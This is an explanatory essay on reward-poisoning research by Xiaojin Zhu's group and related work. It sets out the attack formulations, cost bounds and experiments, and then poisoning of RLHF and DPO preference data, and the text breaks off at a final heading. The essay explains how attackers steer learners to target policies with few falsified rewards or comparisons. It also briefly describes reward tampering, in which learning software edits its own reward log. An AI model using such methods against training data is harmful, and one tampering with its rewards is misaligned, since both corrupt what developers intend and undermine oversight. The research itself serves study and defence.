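# The influence of Xiaojin Zhu's reward-poisoning research on AI safety

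## What reward poisoning is and how Zhu's group came to study it

Reward poisoning is an attack on a machine that learns by trial and error. The machine, called a reinforcement learner, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Anyone who can change those numbers can change what the machine learns without touching its code. Xiaojin (Jerry) Zhu, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, began publishing mathematical work on this attack in 2018. Zhu wrote it with students in Madison and with Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. The work is clearly relevant to AI safety, because developers train chatbots on rewards that come from human judgements, and people can give false judgements. Its influence on safety research is harder to judge, partly because several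 related problems are easily mistaken for reward poisoning.

### Learning from rewards

A news site can learn which articles to show from its visitors' clicks. In the simplest version, it has three articles, shows one to each visitor, and records a 1 for a click and a 0 for no click. It never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on the other two. This is called a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", and each article is an "arm". The site must show some visitors articles that look weak, in case the early results were a fluke, and it shows everyone else the article with the best record.

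Suppose three articles have true click rates of 50, 30 and 10 per cent. Without interference, the site ends up almost always showing the first. An attacker who prefers the second can erase clicks on the first until its recorded rate falls below 30 per cent. The site then settles on the second article, even though its software is working as designed.

Unlike a bandit, a Markov decision process (MDP) can account for what a visitor saw before. It has states (here, what the visitor has just read), actions (the articles on offer), probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and the learner looks for the policy that yields the most reward over the long run. The attacker therefore has a target policy rather than a single favoured article, and changes rewards until the learner adopts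 that policy.

Chatbot developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to those choices so that it can score any answer. They then train the chatbot's policy to score well. An attacker would more likely add or flip comparisons than edit a reward, and a false comparison affects the policy only through the reward model. A theorem about edited rewards therefore does not automatically cover such an attack.

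### Three ways a reward can go wrong

The news site's rewards could mislead it for different reasons. In reward poisoning, someone outside the learning software deliberately changes the rewards. A rival publisher might pay people to click on its own stories, or an employee might edit the click log. In what safety researchers call reward tampering, the software itself changes the rewards. It might gain write access to the log and learn that adding clicks there brings more reward than choosing good articles. The designers may also have specified the reward badly. The log might be accurate but clicks the wrong thing to count, since lurid headlines draw clicks from readers who regret them. "Reward corruption" is the loosest term and covers any gap between the observed reward and the intended one, including gaps caused by faulty sensors and software bugs.

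The distinction determines which results about poisoning also apply to the other cases. A wrong reward has the same effect on a learner whatever its source, so a theorem about how far errors of a given size can push a learner holds for all three. But a theorem about the smallest changes an attack requires assumes someone with a target policy and a reason to keep the changes small, so it doesn't apply to a badly chosen measure of success, which involves neither. Zhu's group proved both kinds of theorem in its work on poisoning.

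An attacker also needs a way to change the reward. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, note that large recommender systems use separate modules to choose the article, collect the click and update the policy. An attacker can interfere when the click is joined to the record of what the site showed. Ma (2021), *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control*, the doctoral thesis of Zhu's student Yuzhe Ma, gives a simpler example in which a group of users submit fake low ratings so that a system stops recommending a film. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a chatbot that uses its users' mood as its reward. When it compliments a hostile user, the user answers with anger, and the chatbot records a negative reward for being friendly.

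Both the thesis and the 2020 paper give Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist remarks in 2016, as a real example. Tay fits reward poisoning only loosely, because Ma describes the users as supplying racist text, which is poisoned input and need not involve a reward.

### From teaching to attacking

Zhu came to study attacks through his research on teaching. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defines machine teaching as the problem of finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. This reverses the usual order, since the teacher already knows the target model and looks for data that will make the student learn it.

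*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways for a learner to find a cut-off point between 0 and 1, where everything below is negative and everything above is positive. To get within 0.001 of the cut-off, a learner given random examples needs on the order of a thousand. A learner that chooses its own questions can halve the remaining interval each time, so it needs about ten. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs to give only two examples, one just below it and one just above, whatever the precision required.

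The teacher must know how the student learns, though. To teach a line through the origin to a learner that uses ordinary least squares, the teacher needs only one point on the line. Many practical learners also shrink their estimates toward zero to avoid fitting noise. The same point would teach such a learner the wrong slope, so the teacher has to place it off the line by exactly enough to cancel the shrinkage, which requires knowing how strong the shrinkage is. The attacks in the later papers also depend on knowing how the learner learns.

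Replace the teacher with someone hostile and the student with a spam filter, and machine teaching becomes data poisoning. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, made that substitution and wrote the attack as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{D}\; R_A(\hat\theta_D) + E_A(D, D_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta_D \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, O_L(D,\theta)$$

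Here $D_0$ is the clean training set and $D$ is the version that the attacker gives the learner. The right-hand side is the inner problem, in which the learner trains on $D$ as usual to find the model $\hat\theta_D$ that minimises its objective $O_L$. The left-hand side is the outer problem, in which the attacker chooses $D$. The term $R_A$ measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and $E_A$ measures how much the attacker had to change. The attacker prefers the data set that achieves the goal with the fewest changes.

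Problems of this kind are generally hard because the attacker can judge a candidate data set only by working out what the learner would make of it. Mei and Zhu developed a method for a broad class of simpler learners, those whose training objective is convex (it has a single valley, so training has one best value to reach). For such learners, a set of equations holds exactly when training has finished. The attacker can substitute these equations for the learner's training problem and use them to calculate how a small change in one data value would affect the trained model. The attacker then repeatedly adjusts the data and retrains the model. The method needs data that can change by small amounts, but changing a label from "spam" to "not spam" is all or nothing, as is flipping a human preference. Mei and Zhu left label-flipping attacks for later work.

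Their experiments were small and deliberately fictitious. In one, the attacker altered measurements of 1,600 wines so that a classifier would treat alcohol as the only sign of quality. The optimised attack reached its goal with an effort of 370 on their scale, compared with 515 for a simple baseline. Another experiment used 101 yearly counts of the days on which Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, was frozen. The attacker wanted to flatten the fitted line, which falls by about 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming. The best attack changed every year's figure a little when large changes carried an extra penalty, but when only the total change counted, it left a hundred figures alone and changed the last one by a large amount. The form of the best attack, and therefore what a defender should look for, depends on how the attacker's effort is measured.

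Mei and Zhu assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely. They called this "a strong assumption" in a footnote and defended it as a starting point.

### From training sets to rewards

An attacker has one chance to tamper with the data for a spam filter that trains once on a fixed data set, but can interfere with a bandit learner after every click, because the learner updates each time. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) handles these repeated attacks with control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through a sequence of inputs. The learner is the system and the attacker's changes are the inputs. With a single step, this reduces to the two-level problem. In Zhu's main multi-step example, the attacker adds a number to a bandit learner's reward in each round. The attacker's objective penalizes the size of each change and each time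 the learner picks an arm other than the one the attacker wants.

Zhu called this "adversarial reward shaping". The name can be confusing, because ordinary reward shaping is a much older, benign technique in which designers add rewards to speed up learning without changing the best policy. The attacker adds rewards to change which policy is best.

The group then studied one type of learner at a time. Kwang-Sung Jun and Yuzhe Ma, both then in Madison, studied attacks on bandits with Zhu and Lihong Li of Google Brain. Their attack does not require knowledge of the arms' true average rewards. Ma was also first author of a companion paper on contextual bandits, which take account of who the visitor is. Ma and Xuezhou Zhang, another of Zhu's students, moved to reinforcement learning with Wen Sun, then at Microsoft Research. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun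 and colleagues, 2019) applies the two-level problem to this setting. The data are a stored log of states, actions and rewards, and the attacker may alter only the rewards. In the inner problem, the learner estimates the environment from the log and computes the best policy for it. The attacker must make the target policy come out as the single best one while changing the rewards as little as possible. The paper describes teaching and attacking as "mathematically equivalent".

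Xuezhou Zhang was first author of the 2020 paper with Ma, Singla and Zhu on learners that update as they go. The first half of Zhang's dissertation, *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking* (2021), covers attacks, and the second half covers learners that resist them. Zhang begins with an attacker who can feed the learner any legitimate data, and concedes that defence against such an attacker is hopeless. Zhang includes this case to lay the mathematical foundation.

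Singla had already written the machine-teaching overview with Zhu, and the work at the Max Planck Institute continued to use the language of teaching. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) covers an attacker who can change either the rewards or the transition probabilities, which determine what happens after an action. In a stock-keeping problem, an attacker might find it easier to manipulate demand than to alter the accounts. Zhu co-wrote that paper and its longer sequel. Singla and Radanovic later published related work without Zhu, including a 2021 paper on defences against reward poisoning, *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which cites the joint papers, and a 2025 paper on poisoning human preference data.

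Young Wu, also in Madison, studied settings with several learners with Zhu. A chapter of Ma's thesis is on the same topic. In it, an outsider alters the payoffs of a game until the players settle on moves the outsider has chosen. The test cases include rock-paper-scissors. Ma notes that a government paying people to volunteer would be solving the same problem.

### Earlier and parallel work

Poisoning attacks on classifiers predate Mei and Zhu by several years. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked one of the standard classifiers of the day, and they cite attacks on simple anomaly detectors going back to 2006. Their method changed one data point at a time and assumed an attacker who knows the training data. They called this assumption generally unrealistic and suggested that a real attacker could substitute similar data. Mei and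 Zhu claimed to contribute a general formulation of poisoning attacks and an efficient way to solve it for many learners. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) lists their paper as one of several in a line of work that starts in 2008.

Reward poisoning owes more to earlier work on rewards. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Haoqi Zhang, then at Harvard, and Parkes (2008) studied how an interested party could attach limited rewards to states so that an agent would follow a policy that suited that party. A year later, in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) studied how to induce one particular policy chosen in advance. They showed that when the party knows the agent's own reward, it can find the incentives with a linear program, a standard and easily solved kind of optimisation.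 They also covered the case where the party has to infer that reward from how the agent responds. Apart from the hostile motive, this is very close to what Ma and colleagues did ten years later, in work they described as a first step in poisoning reinforcement learners. Zhang and colleagues (2020) and Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) later acknowledged the connection, listing Haoqi Zhang and Parkes among earlier work on reward poisoning.

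Yunhan Huang and Quanyan Zhu of New York University worked on a parallel effort, separate from Xiaojin Zhu's group. Quanyan Zhu and Xiaojin Zhu are different researchers. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) appeared in June 2019, four months before the paper by Ma and colleagues. It analysed Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. Huang and Quanyan Zhu found a range of falsified costs within which an attacker can never impose a chosen policy, and conditions under which the attacker can. They also classified attackers by how much they know, from an "omniscient" one who knows the true cost of every action in every state to a "blind" one who knows nothing. They distinguished their subject from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward channels,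 where sensors and bugs cause unintended errors.

Zhang and colleagues later treated the New York attack as a restricted case of their own attack, because its changes depend only on the current state and action, not on the learner's progress. A later safety paper that cites "Huang and Zhu (2019)" is citing the New York work, not the Wisconsin group's.

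## What the proofs show about an attacker who can change rewards

A bandit learner rarely chooses an arm once it looks bad, so an attacker promoting one arm needs to make the others look bad only on the few occasions when the learner tries them. Jun and colleagues proved this for an attacker who sees which arm the learner picked and what reward came back, and who may change that reward by any amount before the learner receives it. The attacker knows which algorithm the learner runs and how noisy the rewards are, but not the arms' true average rewards.

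### Why a bandit is cheap to mislead

Suppose two arms give average rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, and the attacker wants the learner to choose the worse one. The learner is "ε-greedy", which means that in round $t$ it explores with probability $1/t$ by picking an arm at random, and otherwise picks the arm with the best average reward so far.

It is easiest to start with an attacker who does know the averages. Whenever the learner picks the better arm, the attacker subtracts 0.7 from the reward, so that this arm seems to pay 0.1. The attacker leaves the target arm alone. Apart from flukes in the first few rounds, the learner now picks the better arm only when it explores and the random choice happens to fall there. Over $T$ rounds, the expected number of such picks is

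$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{t} \approx \frac{1}{2}(\ln T + 0.58)$$

This comes to about five picks in 10,000 rounds and about seven in a million. At 0.7 per pick, the attacker changes rewards by a total of roughly 3.4 over 10,000 rounds and 5.0 over a million, so a hundred times as many rounds increases the total by about half.

The attacker could instead add 0.7 to the target arm's rewards, making it seem to give 0.9. That would also work, but the attacker would have to change the reward every time the learner chose the target arm, adding a total of about 7,000 over 10,000 rounds.

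Subtracting only 0.5 would fail, because the better arm would still seem to pay 0.3. A fixed subtraction works only if it exceeds the true gap, here 0.6, and a real attacker would rarely know the gap. Jun and colleagues' attacker gets round this by tracking the averages. After each pick of a non-target arm, it subtracts just enough to hold that arm's average below the target's by $2\beta(N)$, where $N$ is the number of times the learner has picked the target and

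$$\beta(N)=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\Big(\log\frac{\pi^2K}{3\delta}+2\log N\Big)}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise and $K$ is the number of arms. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no arm's unaltered average ever strays from its true value by more than $\beta$. The attacker needs twice that margin because the target's average may be too high by one $\beta$ now and too low by one $\beta$ later. With this margin, the learner picks the target in every round in which it does not explore. If the exploration rate falls in proportion to $1/t$, the total cost is at most of order

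$$\Big(\sum_i \Delta_i\Big)\log T + \sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the amount by which arm $i$ truly beats the target. In a simulation with a gap of 0.1, the learner picked the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 when nobody interfered.

The other algorithm they attacked, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), explores without randomness by adding a bonus of $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t / N_i}$ to each arm's average and picking the arm with the highest total. Here $N_i$ is the number of times the learner has picked the arm, so the bonus shrinks with each pick and grows slowly between picks. If the attacker pushes an arm's average down by a further $\Delta_0$, the learner returns to it only when the bonus exceeds $\Delta_0$. Over $T$ rounds, this limits the arm to at most about $9\sigma^2\log T/\Delta_0^2$ picks, which is again logarithmic. In a simulation of ten million rounds,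 the learner picked the target in all but two.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) extended the result to any bandit algorithm that makes only logarithmically many mistakes when not attacked, so the attacker no longer has to know which one it faces. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves that an attacker must change UCB's rewards by a total of at least order $\sqrt{\log T}$ over $T$ rounds, and gives an attack that nearly achieves this minimum. For rewards between 0 and 1, however, *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) puts the minimum at order $\log T$. This is probably because an attacker restricted to that range can lower each reward by at most 1 and must do so repeatedly, while an unrestricted attacker can ruin an arm's average with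 one very large subtraction.

Jun and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed the attacker could change rewards by any amount, and that bounded rewards would need a new analysis. Bounds matter in practice because some rewards, such as clicks, can only be 0 or 1. If the target article gets almost no clicks, the attacker has no room to push the other articles' rewards below it. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) analyses attacks with bounded rewards on bandits that start from a log of past choices.

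### Poisoning a stored data set

A learner that trains on a stored log can't avoid the records that look bad, so the attacker loses the advantage it had against a bandit learner, but it sees all the data at once. The attacker that Ma and colleagues studied also knows exactly how the learner will estimate the environment, and it can change the recorded rewards by any amount.

Their main example is a learner with finitely many states and actions. It averages the rewards recorded for each action in each state and estimates the transition probabilities by counting. The attacker's two-level problem then becomes a single one:

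$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{r,\hat R,Q}\;& \|r-r^0\|_\alpha\\
\text{subject to}\;\;& \hat R(s,a)=\text{average of the rewards } r_t \text{ recorded for } (s,a)\\
& Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\cdot\text{expected value of } Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s')) \text{ in the next state } s'\\
& Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ge Q(s,a)+\varepsilon \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and all } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s)
\end{aligned}$$

The attacker replaces the original rewards $r^0$ with $r$ to make the learner adopt a target policy $\pi^\dagger$. $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. In every state, the target action's value must exceed that of every other action by at least $\varepsilon$, which rules out ties.

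The third line makes the problem easy to solve. An action's value normally depends on the best action in the next state, and taking a maximum is not linear. But the last line guarantees that the target action is the best, so the third line can use the target action instead of a maximum. All the constraints are then linear and the problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the smallest change to the rewards that achieves the margin.

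Such an attack always exists, whatever the target policy. The attacker can write down any table of values in which the target actions win and work backwards to the rewards that would produce it. Ma and colleagues also bounded the cost:

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}^{1/\alpha}\;\le\;\text{cost}\;\le\;\tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\,T^{1/\alpha}$$

$T$ is now the number of records, $n_{\min}$ is the smallest number of records for any action in any state, and $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ measures how far the target action falls short of the best alternative in the worst state, including the margin. With $\alpha=1$, the cost is the total size of the changes. If the number of records doubles and their mix stays the same, both bounds double, whereas a bandit attacker's cost grows only with the logarithm of time.

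Their second learner is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control-engineering tool for systems that respond linearly to the controls and have a quadratic loss. The attacker can impose only a linear policy that would be optimal for some quadratic loss. The learner's fitting step also makes the attack problem hard, so Ma and colleagues solved a stricter, convex version, which may change the rewards more than necessary.

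The experiments measured cost as the square root of the summed squares of the changes ($\alpha=2$):

| Task | Data | Size of the original rewards | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, "stay" or "move" | 4 records | 1.41 | 2 |
| Grid with one goal, different route | one record per action and state | 21.61 | 2.64 |
| Grid with two goals, other goal | one record per action and state | 11.09 | 0.38 |
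| Vehicle steered to another point | 400 records | 112.94 | 0.73 |

Ma and colleagues rightly called the vehicle attack tiny. It changed rewards by about 0.04 per record, where a typical reward is between 5 and 6 in size. But the attacker only wanted the vehicle to stop one unit away from its original destination, and the target rule differed from the clean one almost entirely in a constant offset. In the two-state task, the attacker wanted the opposite of the best policy and had to swap every reward in the log. The experiments support what the bounds suggest for the first learner, that an attack needs only small changes to the rewards when the target policy was already nearly as good as the best one.

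### How large each change must be

A single huge change to a reward would be easy to spot, so Zhang and colleagues let the attacker add or subtract at most $\Delta$ at any step. Their attacker is otherwise very strong, because it knows the environment and sees the whole table of values that the learner, which uses Q-learning, updates after every step. The attacker now tries to minimize the number of steps during which the table does not yet yield the target policy.

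An attacker who adds $\Delta$ at every step forever raises each value by $\Delta+\gamma\Delta+\gamma^2\Delta+\dots=\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the long run, no attack can shift a value further than this in either direction. To reverse the order of two actions, the attacker can push one down and the other up, so it can close a gap of at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. The learner therefore ends up with the correct policy whenever the cap is below

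$$\Delta_{\text{safe}}=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\big[\text{value of best action in } s-\text{value of second best}\big]$$

The values are those of the unpoisoned environment. In the other direction, an attack that imposes the target policy exists whenever the cap is above

$$\Delta_{\text{feasible}}=\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\big[\text{value of best non-target action in } s-\text{value of best target action}\big]_+$$

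where the subscript + means that negative numbers count as zero, and the maximum runs over the states whose actions the attacker cares about. The proof constructs the attack. It moves the two values towards each other by just over half the gap each and works backwards to the rewards, and shifting values by $x$ never requires changing a reward by more than $(1+\gamma)x$.

The running example is a row of five states with a goal at the right end. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall in the leftmost state and head right everywhere else. With a discount of 0.9, the learner is safe if the cap on reward changes is below 0.0069, and the attack is feasible if the cap is above 0.132. The theorems don't settle what happens between these thresholds, and the gap widens as the discount approaches 1. In simulations,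 attacks still succeeded with a cap of 0.1, so the upper threshold is not the true boundary, at least for the simulated learner. The theorems don't cover that learner, because its learning rate was constant.

The example also shows why it helps an attacker to watch the learner. A fixed attack, one that depends only on the current state and action, can make walking into the wall look attractive, but the learner discovers this only by visiting the leftmost state. The rest of the target policy sends it right, so it gets there only through a run of random moves. In the example, each move goes left with probability 0.05 and right with probability 0.95. Each extra state in the row therefore multiplies the expected wait by about 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05), so the wait grows exponentially with the length of the row.

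An adaptive attacker first leads the learner to the leftmost state by making left the preferred action. There the attacker teaches the learner to hit the wall, then works back along the row, teaching it to go right from each state. The attacker has to start with the leftmost state because a learner that already goes right from the second state can't reach it.

For grid-like environments, Zhang and colleagues proved that the number of steps this takes is polynomial in the number of states if the cap is large enough never to limit the attack and the attacker cares about only a few states. The second condition is needed because the bound contains a factor of $(|A|/\varepsilon)^k$, where $k$ is the number of states the attacker cares about, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ is the probability of exploring. With two actions and 10 per cent exploration, this factor is $20^k$.

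On the five-state row, the fixed attack needed about 9,430 steps and the adaptive attack about 30. But the adaptive attacker could change each reward by up to 1, as much as the reward for reaching the goal, while the fixed attacker's cap was 0.2. With both caps at 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones. A fairer comparison used rows of 3 to 12 states, all with a cap of 2. The number of steps needed grew roughly exponentially with the row's length for the best fixed attack found, and linearly for the adaptive attack, which is better than the theorem guarantees. So an attacker that watches the learner can succeed much faster than one that doesn't, but only if it can also make large changes to the rewards.

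### Checking one state at a time

Rakhsha and colleagues assumed less about the learner. Their attacker knows the environment's rewards and transition probabilities but not the learner's algorithm. It assumes only that the learner seeks the highest average reward per step and, if the learner learns while acting, that it makes mistakes less and less often. To be sure of the outcome, the attacker must make the target policy better than every other policy by a margin $\epsilon$. With $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states, there are $|A|^{|S|}-1$ other policies. For two actions and 100 states, that is about $10^{30}$ comparisons, far too many to list.

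They proved that it suffices to beat the target's "neighbours", the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. There are only $|S|(|A|-1)$ of these, or 100 in the same example. The proof rests on a known formula for the difference in average reward between the target policy $\pi$ and any rival $\pi'$:

$$\rho^{\pi}-\rho^{\pi'}=\sum_s \mu^{\pi'}(s)\,\big[Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))-Q^{\pi}(s,\pi'(s))\big]$$

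Here $\rho$ is average reward, $\mu^{\pi'}(s)$ is the share of time that the rival spends in state $s$, and $Q^\pi$ is the value of taking an action and then following the target policy. If the target beats every neighbour, each bracket is positive wherever the two policies differ. Rakhsha and colleagues assume that every policy visits every state, so the weights $\mu^{\pi'}(s)$ are also positive, and the target beats every rival.

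The target also beats any rival that differs from it in several states by at least $\epsilon$. Because the target is the best policy, the rival can switch to the target's action in at least one of those states without losing average reward. Repeating this until only one difference remains turns the rival into a neighbour of the target, with an average reward at least as high as the original rival's. The neighbour trails the target by at least $\epsilon$, so the original rival does too.

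The attacker can then use a convex program to find the smallest change to the rewards. The shares of time depend only on the transition probabilities, so the attacker can compute them in advance, and each comparison becomes a linear condition on the rewards. Like the program of Ma and colleagues, this program has a condition for each state and alternative action, and it always has a solution. Solving the program took 0.01 seconds for four states and 0.8 seconds for 100.

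Changing the transition probabilities is harder, because this also changes the share of time the agent spends in each state, and the problem is no longer convex. An approximate method took 157 seconds for 100 states. There may also be no solution. For example, if every state gives the same reward, no change to the transitions makes one policy better than another. Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze again found in the sequel, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), that the attacker can teach any target policy "under mild conditions".

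As in the two-arm example, an attacker facing a learner that learns as it goes lowers the rewards of non-target actions and leaves those of the target actions alone. A learner that settles on the target policy takes the altered actions less and less often, so the average change to the rewards per step falls towards zero. If the attacker also altered the target actions' rewards, it would have to keep changing rewards for as long as the learner followed the target policy.

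### Several learners

When there are several learners, the best action for each can depend on what the others do. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can edit every learner's rewards in a shared log. The attacker doesn't know the learners' algorithms and assumes only that no learner takes an action if a different action would be better whatever the other learners do. The attacker therefore makes each learner's target action its best one whatever the others do, and uses a linear program to find the smallest change to the rewards that achieves this.

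Attacking the learners one at a time would require larger changes to the rewards. Suppose two players each earn 3 if both choose action 1 and nothing if both choose action 2. If they choose different actions, the one who chose action 1 earns 1 and the other earns 2. Action 1 is always better by one point, so an attacker who wants both to choose it doesn't need to change any rewards. But a player who ignores the other's choices sees rewards of 3 and 1 for action 1, and 2 and 0 for action 2. If the log contains many more of the 1s and 2s, action 2 may look better, and an attacker who treats the players separately would change rewards unnecessarily.

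The method needs a log that contains every combination of actions in every state, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of learners. In the worst cases, the total change the attacker must make to the rewards also grows exponentially, because the attacker has to alter the rewards for every combination.

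## Which later safety research used or cited this work

The attackers in these proofs edit rewards directly, but someone attacking a chatbot's training would usually have to manipulate human comparisons instead. Several later papers study that kind of attack, and they rely on the work of Zhu's group to different degrees. One uses the group's results for some steps of its proofs. Others use none of the group's mathematics and cite it only to show that researchers had already studied reward poisoning elsewhere. The rest don't cite the group. Their authors may have read its work, but they could set up their problem and report their results without it.

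### Borrowed mathematics: how many false comparisons an attack takes

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case of borrowing from Zhu's work. It studies how many false comparisons an attacker must add to a data set before the learner adopts a target policy. It cites nine papers that Zhu co-wrote and uses two of them for steps in its argument. Singla and Radanovic, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, also wrote one of those two with Zhu, so they were partly building on their own work.

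Their attacker is powerful. It knows the environment, the clean data and how the learner trains. It can't change existing comparisons, but it can construct new ones freely. The learner represents each answer by a list of numbers, called its features, and the attacker can produce a pair of answers whose features differ in any way it chooses. With a real chatbot, the attacker would have to start from a prompt and one answer, then find a second answer whose features are at a prescribed distance and direction from those of the first.

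The learner's reward model is a weighted sum of features, with weights $\omega$. Under this model, people prefer one answer to another with probability $1/(1+e^{-\omega\cdot z})$, where $z$ is the difference between the two answers' features. The learner therefore fits the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that keeps the weights small. It then finds the best policy for the fitted reward. The attacker works backwards from the policy it wants to the weights that would produce it, and then to comparisons that would produce those weights.

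In the simplest version, the learner just maximizes the fitted reward. The attacker needs weights that make the target policy the best one. Rakhsha and colleagues showed that the target policy only has to beat the policies that differ from it in one state, and the attacker uses this result. Because the reward is linear in the weights, each of these conditions is a linear inequality. Together the inequalities define a flat-sided region of acceptable weights, and the attacker aims for $\omega^\dagger$, the point in that region closest to the weights that the clean data would give.

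The attacker now needs comparisons that make the learner arrive at $\omega^\dagger$. Nika and colleagues take this step from *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2016) by Ji Liu and Xiaojin Zhu, which they describe as covering the teaching of several kinds of learner, logistic regression among them. Suppose first that there are no clean data, and that the attacker repeats a single comparison $n$ times. Training stops when the pull of the comparisons balances the pull of the penalty:

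$$n\,\frac{z}{1+e^{\omega^\dagger\cdot z}}=\lambda\,\omega^\dagger
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
n\,\frac{x}{1+e^{x}}=\lambda\,\|\omega^\dagger\|^2$$

Here $x=\omega^\dagger\cdot z$ is the gap in score between the two answers. The fraction $x/(1+e^x)$ peaks at about 0.278, when the gap is about 1.28. A comparison has little effect on the weights if the answers are nearly identical, because there is almost no difference to learn from, or if the gap is very large, because the reward model already predicts the preference with confidence. The attacker therefore needs $\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2/0.278$ comparisons, rounded up. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the squared length of $\omega^\dagger$ is 10, that is 36. Mixing different comparisons would not reduce the number, since no comparison can contribute more than 0.278.

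When there are clean data, they usually pull the weights back towards their honest values, and the attacker has to cancel that pull as well. Each clean comparison can pull only so hard, so the total pull grows at most in proportion to the number of clean comparisons, $\bar n$. Nika and colleagues derive the bound

$$\hat n_{\text{RLHF}}\;\le\;\left\lceil\frac{2\bar n+\lambda}{0.278}\,\big(B^2+\|\bar\omega\|\,B\big)\right\rceil$$

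where $\bar\omega$ are the honest weights. The quantity $B$ grows with the number of states and actions and with the margin by which the target policy must win. It is also larger when the target's features are hard to tell apart from those of its neighbours.

This is an upper bound, so an attack with that many comparisons exists, but a much smaller one may work. For example, if the honest weights already make the target policy the best, the attacker needs no false comparisons, yet the formula still gives a number that grows with the size of the clean data set.

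Developers normally also penalize the chatbot's policy for drifting from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The best policy then chooses actions at random, with some more likely than others, so the one-state-difference condition taken from Rakhsha and colleagues no longer fits. In this version of the argument, which is the closest to practice, Nika and colleagues replace that condition with a measure of the distance between policies. They still draw on Liu and Zhu by treating the reward model as a logistic regression that the attacker can teach.

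### Comparing RLHF with DPO

DPO skips the reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons directly. This is again a logistic regression, so the same constant appears. For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound, a number of false comparisons that no attacker can do without:

$$\hat n_{\text{DPO}}\;\ge\;2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2\times 0.278}\big(d-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\big)^2\right\rceil-\bar n$$

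Here $d$ is the distance between the parameters of the target and reference policies, and $\epsilon'$ is the error the attacker will tolerate. The learner needs a certain total number of comparisons to move a distance $d$ against the penalty. The bound subtracts the size of the clean data set from this total because every clean comparison might happen to help the attacker. Nika and colleagues point out that with enough clean data, the right-hand side falls below zero and the bound becomes trivial.

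They compare the two methods by dividing the lower bound for DPO by an upper bound for RLHF. They conclude from this ratio that the further the target is from the reference policy, the better DPO resists the attack relative to RLHF.

That conclusion depends on how they set up the penalties. With no clean data, no tolerance for error and the same features for both methods, the reward weights that produce the target policy are $\beta$ times the change in the policy's parameters, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. In that case, an attack on RLHF takes about $\lambda\beta^2d^2/0.278$ comparisons and an attack on DPO about $\lambda d^2/0.278$, a ratio of $1/\beta^2$ at any distance. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO looks a hundred times harder to attack only because the same $\lambda$ applies to reward weights in one method and to policy parameters ten times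 as large in the other. A developer could remove the difference by setting $\lambda$ separately for each method. With clean data, the guaranteed ratio rises with distance, but only towards the same $1/\beta^2$.

All these results concern linear reward models and correspondingly simple policies. Nika and colleagues say it isn't clear whether such attacks are feasible for more general models.

### What a later paper took from Nika and colleagues

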